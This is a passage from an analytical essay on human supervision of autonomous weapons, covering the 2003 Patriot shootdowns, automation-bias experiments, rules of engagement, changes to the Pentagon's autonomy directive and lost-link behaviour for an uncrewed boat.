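A good link gives the supervisor a current picture and a stop command that arrives in time. The supervisor still has to recognise that an attack is wrong and decide to stop it. They may fail to do so because they accept the software's mistaken advice, lose concentration during a long, quiet watch, or have more vehicles than they can follow.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

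In the first two weeks of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three aircrew. Patriot, a ground-based system that fires missiles at aircraft and other missiles, can operate with a person in the loop or on the loop. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each engagement, while in automatic mode the system fires unless the operator stops it (Hawley, 2017, *Patriot Wars*).

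The first aircraft was a British Tornado, descending towards its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March. According to the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), Patriot's software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The Patriot crew saw the missile symbol coming straight at them. Their equipment sent out a coded signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but got no reply. With about one minute to decide, they fired, as their self-defence rules allowed, and killed both men aboard.

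Much had gone wrong before that minute began. The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just the ones Iraq might have, so a descending jet could match them. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, probably a power failure, that its crew didn't know about. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, simpler identification signal. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and couldn't see the wider air picture. The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The inquiry found that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

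The inquiry made 12 recommendations, five of which are listed in the public summary. Two of these are to do more research into how the Tornado's identification equipment fails and to coordinate the use of airspace more closely. The other three are about sharing the report, learning from it and following up on what the Americans changed. The RAF commander who reviewed the inquiry added that every aircraft should have its identification signal checked after take-off, and that any failure of the equipment should trigger a cockpit warning.

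Ten days later a Patriot missile killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot flying an F/A-18 back to his carrier. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports the findings of US Central Command. One battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told a command centre, which labelled the track as a missile. Seconds later a second battery, nearer the front, made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was aimed at it. Each report made the others seem more credible, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

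Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, gives a different account of the launch. After the Tornado, commanders wanted a "second look" before any engagement, so they put the launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false missile track. The officer in charge at battalion level ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. With no ballistic missile to intercept, the missile homed in on the F/A-18.

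Central Command's spokeswoman said no disciplinary action was warranted, but Hawley says an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer, who could have aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thinks the board was judging with hindsight, and doubts that the crew ever knew they had fired at a friendly jet.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported that Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and that none of them caused damage. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, so friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one. If the software had mistaken one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have produced about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, and nearly a third of all alarms would have been wrong. A crew taught to trust the system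 would have had no reason to expect so many false alarms.

The Board recommended fixing the identification signals, sharing more information between air-defence systems, and giving operators more control, with new software, displays and training to match. The Air Force had already gone further by taking away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence. No Patriot fired again during the invasion, but no more ballistic missiles came either, so the restriction's effect on missile defence was never tested.

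Neither shootdown supports the idea that a veto is enough. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide, far longer than the five seconds that Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to guarantee. They spent it looking at the software's conclusion, with no independent information to check it against. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated.

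### Accepting the software's mistakes

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice more than its accuracy justifies. Mary Cummings, an engineer and former Navy pilot, argued in a 2004 paper on time-critical decisions that highly automated aids are poorly suited to military command. The aids will sometimes be wrong, and people in a hurry tend to stop looking for evidence against them. She preferred to automate routine work and keep people actively making decisions.

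People also sometimes overrule software that is right. In 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. A supervisor can also do harm by vetoing a correct decision to fire, for instance by nervously calling off the interception of a real missile.

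The largest experiment on automation bias in a military setting is Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), which surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. (Horowitz also argues that judgment before launch can be enough.) Participants had to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's, using features such as tail shape. After five practice rounds, they judged ten partly obscured aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds they then received advice, attributed at random to an AI or a human analyst, either extensively tested and trained or still in training. The advice was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer.

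They changed their answer 23% of the time. Describing the AI as extensively tested raised the rate by only 1.7 percentage points, and harder images raised it by 3.5. Willingness to defer to the AI seems to increase with a little knowledge of AI and decrease with a lot. People with the least background in AI switched about 20% of the time after AI advice, those with a middling amount 25%, and those with the most 16%.

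These figures don't show how often people trusted the AI wrongly, because they also include switches to a correct answer. Participants did little better than guessing in practice, averaging 2.65 correct answers out of five (53%, against 50% for guessing), so they had good reason to take advice.

In the 2026 study, Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university.

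| | Matched public | West Point cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in practice rounds | 52% | 77% |
| Changed their answer after advice | 23% | 14% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as an adjusted share of easier rounds where the AI was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The last row is the most useful because it covers only cases where the advice was wrong. After adjustment for practice scores, age, sex and views of AI, the cadets still followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public. The 95% confidence intervals don't overlap (4.4–12.1% for cadets, 15.0–21.3% for the public).

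Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds. This figure probably exaggerates their distrust, because the researchers counted advice as followed only if the participant switched to match it. Their sample is about as large as the number of easier rounds with AI advice, so it seems to include people who already had the right answer and kept it.

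The results are encouraging about soldiers but don't show that West Point's training caused the difference. The academy selects its students, the cadets volunteered, and the two surveys took place three years apart.

The task was also easier than supervising a weapon because participants judged the aircraft before they saw any advice, whereas a supervisor usually sees the software's label first. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research showing that people agree more often with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own. The experiment also could not test errors of omission, where someone fails to act because nothing prompts them to, and letting a wrong attack go ahead is often an error of this kind.

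Better software may not help supervisors catch its mistakes. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with ones whose accuracy varies. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of more than 100 studies in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than whichever of the two was better alone. Adding a person tended to improve results when the person was better at the task than the AI, and worsen them when the AI was better.

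Those averages cover many civilian tasks, and a veto is meant to catch rare, serious errors, so it could be worth having even if it lowered average accuracy. But the averages suggest that a veto is most useful when the supervisor has information the software doesn't, such as a report that a friendly patrol has just entered the area.

### Losing concentration on a long watch

After the Patriot shootdowns, the general in charge of the Army's air-defence school asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Psychologists have studied this problem since the 1940s, when Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. People missed noticeably more of the jumps after the first half-hour.

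Hawley thinks it is unrealistic to expect people to watch an automated system closely for long periods when almost nothing happens. When something does go wrong, they notice it late and need time to understand it. They also lose skills they no longer practise. Mitchell and colleagues make a similar argument about office software that carries out tasks by itself. Its users approve so many requests that they stop reading them, which the paper calls "approval fatigue". Inattention can therefore come from too many decisions as well as too few, and a supervisor of loitering munitions could face both problems in one shift.

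Misplaced trust explains the Patriot shootdowns better than boredom does. The crew that fired at the Tornado had noticed the track and knew they had to decide whether to fire. They might have understood the situation better if they had been more closely involved beforehand, but a more alert crew with the same screen and training could easily have fired too.

Supervising a small drone that attacks ten minutes after launch puts little strain on attention. Attention is more likely to lapse with a boat that patrols for a week, or a munition that circles for nine hours as the Harpy can, because the supervisor may see hundreds of harmless contacts before the one that matters.

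### How many vehicles one person can follow

Robotics researchers estimate the number of vehicles an operator can handle, called fan-out, with a simple formula:

Fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a vehicle can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the operator needs each time to deal with it. If a vehicle can work alone for 60 seconds and each interaction takes 15 seconds, the operator can deal with four others in that time and so supervise five in all (60/15 + 1). If each interaction also involves 15 seconds of waiting, perhaps for an image to arrive over a slow link, it takes 30 seconds and the operator can supervise only three vehicles (60/30 + 1).

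The formula assumes that vehicles need attention one at a time, but attacks tend to happen together. If five munitions reach an enemy column and find targets at the same moment, the operator needs 75 seconds to check them all. If they all strike within 20 seconds, the operator can fully check only the first. An operator who can comfortably fly five vehicles may therefore be able to supervise only one attack.

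Field trials with swarms seem to contradict this. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) answer yes to the question in their title, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* They studied the last exercise of a DARPA programme, held in November 2021 in a mock town at Fort Campbell, a US Army base. One commander at a time, wearing a virtual-reality headset, directed ground robots and small drones, some real and some simulated. An algorithm estimated the commander's workload every few seconds from wearable sensors and other data, and 3.2% of its 12,181 estimates indicated overload.

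But the commander gave broad orders, such as to survey a building, rather than checking a hundred separate decisions. Software chose suitable robots nearby, planned their routes and sent replacements when batteries ran low. The commander also decided when to start each phase of a plan the team had written beforehand. According to Oregon State University, Adams compared the commander to a quarterback who chooses a play and makes small adjustments. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes how another team in the same programme tried to have one operator direct more than 150 vehicles through mission-level objectives.

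The robots also identified targets easily, because printed codes around the town stood for enemies, civilians and explosives. A robot that read a code looked up its meaning in a table, so nobody had to work out who was a fighter and who was a civilian. The two commanders in the study had helped develop the system, and they had reliable links to the battlefield, although individual robots sometimes lost contact. The study measured workload and mission success, not whether a commander would have caught the error if a robot had been about to attack the wrong target.

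Adams and colleagues offer good evidence that one person can direct a hundred robots, but almost none that one person can veto their attacks. If every robot needed a 15-second check at once, the operator would take 25 minutes to finish them all. Commanding a swarm this way is closer to setting limits before launch than to supervising each attack.

### The 20-second approvals reported in Gaza

People can also approve attacks too quickly even when they are not under attack themselves. The best-known allegation concerns Lavender, the Israeli system mentioned earlier. In April 2024 the Israeli news sites +972 Magazine and Local Call published interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, who said Lavender had marked tens of thousands of Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target and handling dozens a day. The officers said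 the main check was often whether the target was a man.

The Israeli military replied that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people to attack. It said analysts must examine each target independently to confirm that an attack would comply with international law and the military's own rules.

Kahn and colleagues say in a footnote that the early reports of approvals within seconds were "likely incorrect". They cite a December 2024 Washington Post investigation and attribute the outcome to the level of confidence Israeli commanders chose to accept.

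The officers had first-hand knowledge, but six people can't show how common the practice was. The military's answer describes what analysts were supposed to do, but some may have done much less. Records of how long each approval took would help settle the matter, but Israel hasn't published any.

Under either account, analysts were making decisions about individual people before a strike, not vetoing an autonomous weapon in flight. If the officers are right, requiring approval did little to slow the process. If Kahn and colleagues are right, the threshold that commanders set mattered more than the analysts' decisions, and an analyst who followed it carefully could still have approved many wrong targets.

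### What might make supervision better

The remedy that the Patriot inquiries support most is giving supervisors information that doesn't come from the weapon. The British inquiry thought that a wider view of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly. The Defense Science Board also wanted better identification signals and more information sharing between systems. For a loitering munition, the equivalent might be a second drone's camera or a live map of friendly units.

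Training probably helps, though the evidence is indirect. It could explain the cadets' results, but they don't prove it. After 2003 the Army taught Patriot crews that the system can be wrong and how to question its classifications. But Hawley reported in 2017 that similar incidents occurred in tests of new software, especially when events didn't follow the script. The Army hadn't lengthened the training much, and it moved operators to other jobs before they became expert. Hawley recommends practice on hard cases rather than drills that crews can pass by rote.

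A forced delay would probably have saved the Tornado, because its changing flight path would have given the software new evidence. Waiting helps much less if no new evidence arrives, and it can be fatal if the missile is real, so a delay suits attacks on trucks better than defence against missiles. In Hawley's account of the F/A-18 case, the Army had introduced a pause, but a single order to prepare removed it, because "ready" meant something different in the software than it did to the people. The pause would have been safer if firing had required a separate command.

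Displays that show uncertainty have mixed support. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as well tested, while the matched sample of the public barely distinguished between tested and untested advisers. Information about reliability may help only people who know how to use it. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review which found that the best designs push users to check the answer themselves. Explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can increase misplaced trust. A display that makes the supervisor label the target before showing the software's label would fit the review's finding better than one that adds "94% confident" to an icon.

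Giving each supervisor fewer vehicles is the measure most clearly supported by arithmetic, but there is hardly any direct evidence for it because the swarm trials didn't measure how often supervisors missed errors. It also requires more supervisors, and Ukraine, for one, doesn't have the people. Limiting how many vehicles may attack at once would require fewer people. A supervisor could watch ten munitions search and let only one attack at a time, although some targets would escape while the other munitions waited.

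Rotating supervisors before they tire is also sensible. Mitchell and colleagues recommend it, along with deliberate interruptions that make users stop and think. Their paper is about office software, so both ideas would still need testing on military crews.

### An experiment on the veto itself

None of these studies compares the same weapon with and without a supervisor who can stop it. Researchers could test this in a simulator with trained operators and a perfect link. They would randomly assign identical attacks to three groups. In the first, the weapon would act alone. In the second, a supervisor could veto the attack, and in the third, a person would have to approve it. The researchers would then count the wrong attacks that went ahead and the right attacks that a person stopped.

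In the experiment, wrong attacks would have to be rare and watches long, because otherwise operators would stay more alert than they do in real life. Because wrong attacks would be rare, the experiment would have to be large. If the weapon alone struck wrongly in 4% of attacks and a veto cut that to 2%, researchers would need roughly 1,140 attacks in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would need more if each operator handled many attacks, because one person's decisions tend to be similar. Varying the number of vehicles and the length of the watch would show which failure mattered most.

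The experiment should also include mission planners. A commander who expects a supervisor to catch mistakes may allow a larger search area or a longer list of targets, and the extra errors could outnumber the ones the supervisor stops. Researchers could give several planning staffs the same mission, tell only half that a supervisor will monitor the weapon, and compare the limits they set.

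## Rules of engagement loaded before launch

When a supervisor has no link to a weapon, or has one but misses a mistake, the only restraint left is the orders the weapon carried at launch. Those orders can replace a supervisor for some purposes, such as enforcing a time limit on permission to attack, which requires only a clock that jamming doesn't stop. The orders are a poor replacement when somebody has to notice that a target is no longer lawful.

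### What the orders contain

Rules of engagement draw on law, policy and tactical caution, so they are often stricter than the law of war. They begin with positive identification, which is how certain a force must be that an object is a lawful target before attacking it. Certainty can be misplaced even when every source agrees. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes leading a US Army Ranger platoon through a long firefight in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all pointed to enemy fighters. Ramos authorised fire, but it hit the wrong location and wounded two Rangers.

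A hostile act is an attack or other use of force against a unit or the people it protects. Hostile intent is the threat of an imminent attack, which soldiers have to infer from behaviour, for example when a boat speeds towards a warship and ignores warnings. US forces may defend themselves against either, even when their other orders forbid them to fire.

Self-defence is a weaker reason to fire for an uncrewed weapon than for a crewed one, because it has no crew to save and its commander can choose to lose it. Yet since 2023 the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons has not required senior review for supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles, provided that they fire only at equipment. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the original directive, points out in *NOTEWORTHY* (2023) that this exemption isn't limited to urgent or massed attacks, as the similar one for crewed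 ships and bases is. The analyst Zachary Kallenborn observes in Breaking Defense's *DoD's clarified AI policy flashes 'green light' for robotic weapons* (2023) that in enemy territory, almost any weapon could count as "defending" the machine that carries it.

Air-defence units work under one of three control orders. Under "weapons hold" they may fire only in self-defence or on a specific order. "Weapons tight" lets them fire at targets they have identified as hostile, and "weapons free" lets them fire at anything they haven't identified as friendly. The choice between "tight" and "free" matters most for unknown objects, because "free" lets units fire at them.

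A no-strike list names protected places such as hospitals and religious sites. A collateral damage estimate predicts the civilian harm from an attack, based on the weapon's blast, the surrounding buildings and the number of people likely to be there at that hour. If the estimate is high, a more senior officer usually has to approve the attack, but the weapon can't get that approval while it is out of contact.

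### What software can check

Some rules leave almost nothing to interpret, so a commander can know before launch how the weapon will apply them. Other rules require a judgment about events that haven't happened yet. Software can estimate a person's intent, and may do so better than a tired soldier, but the commander has to launch the weapon without having seen the situation in which it will make that estimate.

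| Rule | What software can measure | What remains to interpret |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit | The time on its clock | Nothing |
| Permitted area | Its estimated position | Little, if the estimate is good |
| Target class | Match with stored shapes, sounds or radar signals | Whether this particular object is still a lawful target |
| No-strike list | Distance from stored coordinates | Protected places that aren't on the list, and people who move |
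| Positive identification | A confidence score | Whether the score is reliable in these conditions |
| Hostile act | A launch flash or an incoming missile | Who fired, and at whom |
| Hostile intent | Speed, heading, a radar pointed at the unit | What the other side means to do |
| Collateral damage and proportionality | Blast radius and distance from known buildings | Who is there now, and what the attack is worth |
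| Surrender | A white flag, raised hands, lifeboats | Whether it is genuine, and who is included |

Planners can replace some of the rules in the lower rows with stricter ones based on things a machine can measure. They might program a munition not to attack if another vehicle is within 200 metres, rather than require it to weigh civilian harm. This rule blocks some lawful attacks, and it still permits an unlawful one if the sensors miss a parked bus.

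Such substitutes work best where little can confuse the sensors. Ramos thinks autonomous weapons may be workable in the open ocean or at high altitude, but not in close combat on the ground, where a child crouching by a road could be playing, hurt or planting a bomb. A distance rule helps little there, because fighters and civilians use the same street.

An area limit is not enough by itself. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, quotes a Ukrainian drone maker, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, on sending autonomous drones into a selected area: "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". If the weapon behaves this way, whoever draws the boundary must be certain that no protected person or object is inside or will enter.

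The chair of the UN expert group on autonomous weapons included some measurable limits in an April summary, according to JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them*. Under these limits, states would confine the weapons to "a defined perimeter" and prevent them from significantly changing their own mission parameters. States would also ensure timely deactivation, which would have to be automatic if there is no link.

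### The duty to call off an attack

Fixed limits help more with some legal duties than with others. A narrow target class in an empty area does much to satisfy distinction, the duty to separate military targets from civilians. Proportionality is harder to settle in advance because the expected civilian harm and the military advantage can both change. Sinking a frigate that guards a harbour may bring a large advantage before a landing and very little the day after. Planners can meet part of the duty of precaution before launch by checking the target and choosing weapons and timing that reduce civilian harm, but the duty also includes calling off an attack that has gone wrong.

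That duty is in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Attackers must cancel or suspend an attack "if it becomes apparent" that the target isn't military, that it has special protection, or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive. The article doesn't specify to whom this must become apparent.

When Britain ratified the protocol in 1998, it declared that the duty extends only to those with "the authority and practical possibility to cancel or suspend the attack". On this reading, a supervisor whose uplink is jammed has no duty to cancel, however clearly the video shows a mistake. The duty also doesn't arise if nobody is watching, because it depends on the mistake becoming apparent to someone.

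A wider reading also counts what the weapon detects. If a munition's camera records a white flag, the attacking force in a sense has that information, and it chose a design that does not act on it. One can also argue that the real breach comes earlier, when the force arranges not to see changes, because Article 57 requires constant care to spare civilians.

The narrow reading fits the wording best, because the law addresses people. But taken alone it would give a force a reason to know less, so it makes sense only together with the duties that apply before launch. Planners who expect to lose contact should list what might become apparent during the attack, and program the weapon to break off if its sensors detect anything on the list. They shouldn't launch if the sensors can't detect something on the list that is both likely and serious.

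Radio silence differs from jamming because a commander who stays quiet to protect the ship could still send an abort. Stopping the attack remains practically possible, so Britain's declaration doesn't excuse a failure to do so. Elliot Winter, who wrote the JURIST article, would go further and keep autonomous weapons under direct human control throughout, a standard that a weapon sent out under radio silence couldn't meet.

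More than 170 states are parties to the protocol, including Britain, France, Germany, China, Russia and Ukraine. The United States, Israel, Iran, India, Pakistan and Turkey are not, but they must still follow customary law, which develops from what states do out of a sense of legal duty. The ICRC's 2005 study of this law includes a duty to do "everything feasible" to cancel or suspend such attacks. The treaty is a little stricter because it makes no exception for what isn't feasible. The United States has criticised the study's methods, so the exact US obligation is open to argument.

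### The clause the Pentagon dropped

In the 2012 version of its directive on autonomous weapons, the US Department of Defense required designers to ensure that semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms would not, "in the event of degraded or lost communications", select and attack anything an operator hadn't already chosen. The department left this requirement out of the 2023 version.

| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
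|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform that loses contact | Its design must prevent it from choosing and attacking new targets | No such clause |
| Which semi-autonomous weapons skip senior review | Those that comply with the clause above, where it applies | Those with no mode in which they are intended to work autonomously |
| Limits on engagements | Time | Time, area and other relevant constraints |
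| If the weapon can't keep to them | End the engagement or "seek" operator input | End the engagement or "obtain" operator input |
| What testing must achieve | "Ensure" that the weapon meets these requirements | Give "sufficient confidence" that it does |

The 2012 clause never applied to weapons that the department classed as autonomous, and senior officials could still approve a weapon that fell outside it.

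The drafters most likely dropped it because they thought it redundant. A drone designed to pick its own targets when the link fails has an autonomous mode, and the 2023 version requires senior review for any weapon with such a mode unless another exemption applies. On paper, then, the drone faces much the same scrutiny as before.

The two versions differ more when something goes wrong. Engineers could test for compliance with the 2012 clause by cutting the link and watching what the drone did. The 2023 category depends on what the weapon's users intend. If a software fault makes a drone choose a new target after losing contact, the drone still counts as semi-autonomous because nobody intended it to do that. Only the general duties to test it and minimise failures then apply.

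The old clause would also have helped with the scattered tanks in Just Security's example by barring drones without a communications link from attacking tanks the operator hadn't selected. Someone would still have had to decide whether a lone tank belonged to the original formation.

The 2023 version of the directive added some protection. Scharre concludes that the Pentagon cannot field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and area. But the directive sets no maximum for either, and the limits only have to match what commanders and operators intend. The change from "seek" to "obtain" could matter more under jamming, because a weapon that requests input but receives none has to end the engagement. This applies only when the weapon can't stay within its limits, so one that loses its link while still inside them may carry on.

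Before the rewrite, supervised defensive weapons qualified for the exemption only if they were on the base or ship they protected, where someone could switch them off by hand. They can now qualify from elsewhere on a network. The directive doesn't directly address whether they may fire after the network fails, but Breaking Defense interprets the change as allowing it. That could save a base if the enemy jams its network before a missile attack, but it could also leave nobody able to stop a malfunction.

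The Pentagon does not appear to have publicly explained why it dropped the lost-link clause. Before the revision was released, Horowitz, who then headed the responsible office, told reporters that it was "not a major policy change," according to Breaking Defense (2023). Human Rights Watch reports that an unnamed official explained other wording changes to campaigners, saying that "shall" became "will" because of a style guide and that the department deleted a reference to "control" for technical accuracy.

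Outside experts paid the deletion little attention. Kahn (2023), in *Decoding the Defense Department’s Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, describes the update as a clarification and doesn't discuss the clause. Scharre's line-by-line commentary doesn't mention it either. He had promised to cover only the most significant changes, so the deletion may have seemed minor even to someone who had helped write the original.

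A law passed in December 2023 requires the defense secretary to notify the congressional defense committees within 30 days of any change to the directive and explain it, according to the Congressional Research Service. The law came too late for the 2023 version, but it covers the rewrite that President Trump ordered in June.

### Limits drawn on a map

Michael Carey, president of the American Society for AI, proposes a more detailed system of advance limits in the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026). Testers would first certify how reliably each weapon carries out each "program", meaning a combination of target classes, engagement rules and level of autonomy. Commanders would then divide the battlefield into cells, classify the risk in each, and set a temporary limit on autonomy there. The weapon would carry this map and change its behaviour as it moved between cells, without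 needing a message.

In a cell with no civilians or friendly troops, a suitably certified weapon could attack a defined class of target by itself until the time ran out. In a cell with a hospital, only weapons with a higher rating could choose targets. The rest would need direct human control, so they couldn't attack there if they lost their link.

Armies already limit attacks by place and time. In a kill box, for instance, aircraft may attack during set hours without coordinating each strike with the ground commander, while no-fire areas restrict attacks. A pilot in a kill box still has to identify each target, whereas Carey would let the weapon do that in low-risk cells.

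Under the proposal, the weapon falls back to its most restrictive mode when a time window expires or it crosses a boundary, and it stays in that mode until someone loads a new designation. Losing the link alone does not trigger this fail-safe.

The time limit is the more dependable half of the system. A clock that drifts by one part in a million is off by only 0.02 seconds after six hours. Position is harder to track without satellite navigation, because inertial navigation adds up measured movements and so accumulates errors. Carey accepts this and would not certify a weapon to act autonomously in a cell if the weapon's position were too uncertain.

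Suppose a boat must stay inside a box 40 km on each side, and its navigation drifts by one nautical mile (1.85 km) an hour, which would be good for inertial equipment. To be sure of staying in the box, the boat must keep 5.6 km inside every edge after three hours, which leaves 52% of the area, and 11.1 km after six hours, which leaves 20%. Small, cheap drones drift much faster. An enemy might transmit false satellite signals instead of noise, and the boat could then leave the box without detecting any error.

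A larger weakness is that the map can go out of date. Carey argues that choosing a program before launch isn't enough, partly because changing it during the mission requires a link, but changing a cell's classification requires one too. The map includes the hospital but not a column of refugees that sets out after launch. Carey acknowledges that keeping the designations right as the battle moves is "the real work".

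Short windows are the main protection against such changes. If changes that matter happen at random, once every T hours on average, the chance of at least one during a window of t hours is

P = 1 − e^(−t/T)

If changes occur once every 12 hours on average, the chance of at least one change is 39% in a six-hour window and 8% in a one-hour window. A commander who knows how busy an area is could use this estimate to choose the window's length, although real changes often come in clusters.

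The system would also record who made each designation, when they made it and when it expires, so investigators could ask whether that officer had good reason to classify the cell as empty. This is a fairer basis for blame than a decision a supervisor made in three seconds while looking at a frozen picture.

### A silent boat and a surrendering frigate

Suppose a navy sends an armed uncrewed boat into a 40 km by 40 km area of sea. Its radio and radar transmitters are off, but it listens for orders. From 06:00 to 12:00 it may fire missiles at one class of enemy frigate and at nothing else. The planners forbid an attack if the boat detects another vessel within 2 km of the frigate, and this rule substitutes for a judgment of proportionality.

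At 09:00, twelve fishing boats enter the box. At 09:20, a frigate of the listed class, damaged in an earlier fight, stops. Its crew lower their flag, raise a white one and start launching lifeboats.

The armed boat won't target a fishing boat if its software classifies correctly. The main danger to the fishing crews is a missile meant for the frigate. If the 12 boats were scattered at random, there would be about a 9% chance that at least one was within 2 km of the frigate, so the distance rule would seldom stop the navy from attacking. In a busy fishing ground with 100 boats scattered the same way, the rule would prevent just over half of attacks.

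The armed boat also has to detect the fishing boats, and with its radar off it relies on a camera about 3 metres above the water. In clear weather, that camera can see the top of a 25-metre mast from about 24 km, but the curvature of the Earth hides a small fishing boat that rises only 2 metres above the water beyond about 11 km. From 15 km away, the frigate would seem to be alone. The planners should require the armed boat to come within about 9 km of the frigate before it attacks, so that its camera can pick up a fishing boat 2 km beyond the frigate. At that distance, the frigate is also more likely to spot the armed boat.

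The surrender is a bigger problem because the frigate still passes the tests for class, place and time. Its lifeboats might block the attack by accident, since they count as other vessels within 2 km, but only once they are in the water and visible to the camera. Article 41 of the protocol protects people who "in the circumstances, should be recognized" as having surrendered. That covers more than "apparent" because it includes signs an attacker ought to have noticed. A lowered flag and a crew taking to lifeboats are both long-established signs of surrender at sea.

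Planners could have foreseen this and forbidden attacks on a ship that has stopped and is launching lifeboats. The rule would sometimes spare a frigate that could still fight, and an enemy might fake the signs, although feigning surrender is illegal. But a stopped ship is unlikely to go far, and the navy could send an aircraft to look, so it would lose much less by holding fire than it would with a missile launcher about to drive away.

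If headquarters ashore hears the frigate's radio message or gets a report from an aircraft, it can also send an abort order, which the boat can receive without breaking silence. The cancellation rule in Article 57 mainly concerns attacks that may affect civilians on land, and for fighting at sea the article requires only "all reasonable precautions". But the ban on attacking people who have surrendered also applies at sea, so headquarters must send the order once it learns of the surrender. If the enemy is jamming the boat's receiver, the outcome depends on the instructions the planners gave it for losing contact.

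### Choosing what the boat does without contact

A boat that is keeping radio silence needs a way to tell whether it is being jammed. A shore station could broadcast a coded "continue" message every ten minutes, and the boat could treat the link as lost after missing three in a row. If jamming began just after the 08:40 message, the boat would miss its third message at 09:10, ten minutes before the frigate stopped.

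| Lost-link behaviour | What the boat does from 09:10 | Effect on the frigate's crew | Cost to the navy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return | Leaves the box for a set point | Safe from this boat | The mission ends, and an enemy may follow the boat home |
| Loiter | Waits at a set position with its weapons locked | Safe unless contact returns and nobody mentions the surrender | The boat uses fuel and is easier to find and capture |
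| Hold fire | Keeps patrolling and tracking ships but can't attack | As for loitering | Enemy warships can pass while the jamming lasts |
| Continue | May attack within its limits until noon | At risk unless a preset rule covers surrender | None at first, but a wrongful attack could be very costly |

A navy can combine these responses in stages. The boat might hold fire for an hour, then return while it still has enough fuel. Waiting for three missed messages keeps the boat from abandoning the mission over a brief fault, but also leaves it free to attack for up to half an hour after the last contact.

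Holding fire is a sensible default when the target can wait or civilians may appear. The boat can still gather information while it waits. But if the commander expects jamming throughout the mission, holding fire limits an armed boat to scouting. Letting the weapon continue is easiest to defend when the window is short, the target is distinctive and the area is likely to stay empty. Here, continuing would have been reasonable at 06:30 but wrong at 09:20, although the boat and its orders hadn't changed.

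An enemy who learned which behaviour a navy had chosen could exploit it by jamming a boat that holds fire or setting out decoys for one that continues. Varying the choice between missions would make this harder. Planners could also vary the choice by place if they added lost contact to the triggers in Carey's fail-safe. After missing its messages, the boat would then hold fire near the fishing grounds and continue only in the cells farther out.

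## How weapons have performed after losing contact

Drones in Ukraine now routinely finish attacks after jamming has cut them off from their pilots. In most well-documented cases, a person had already chosen the target. Published estimates suggest that these drones hit a chosen target far more often than manually flown drones do. Nobody appears to have published figures on how often drones that choose their own targets choose the wrong ones.

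### From piloted drones to drones that search

Early in the full-scale war in Ukraine, pilots steered small attack drones by video all the way to impact, which left the drones vulnerable to jamming until the end. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a paper from early 2025 that draws on dozens of interviews, describes portable Russian jammers that protect a radius of 200–300 metres around a valuable vehicle or position. A pilot would fly a drone for several kilometres and then lose it in the last few seconds. Ukrainian jamming often disrupted Ukrainian drones too. The American company Skydio designed its X2 scout drone to army requirements from the early 2010s, with fixed radio frequencies. Russian jamming cut the X2's links so badly that Ukrainian soldiers came to distrust it.

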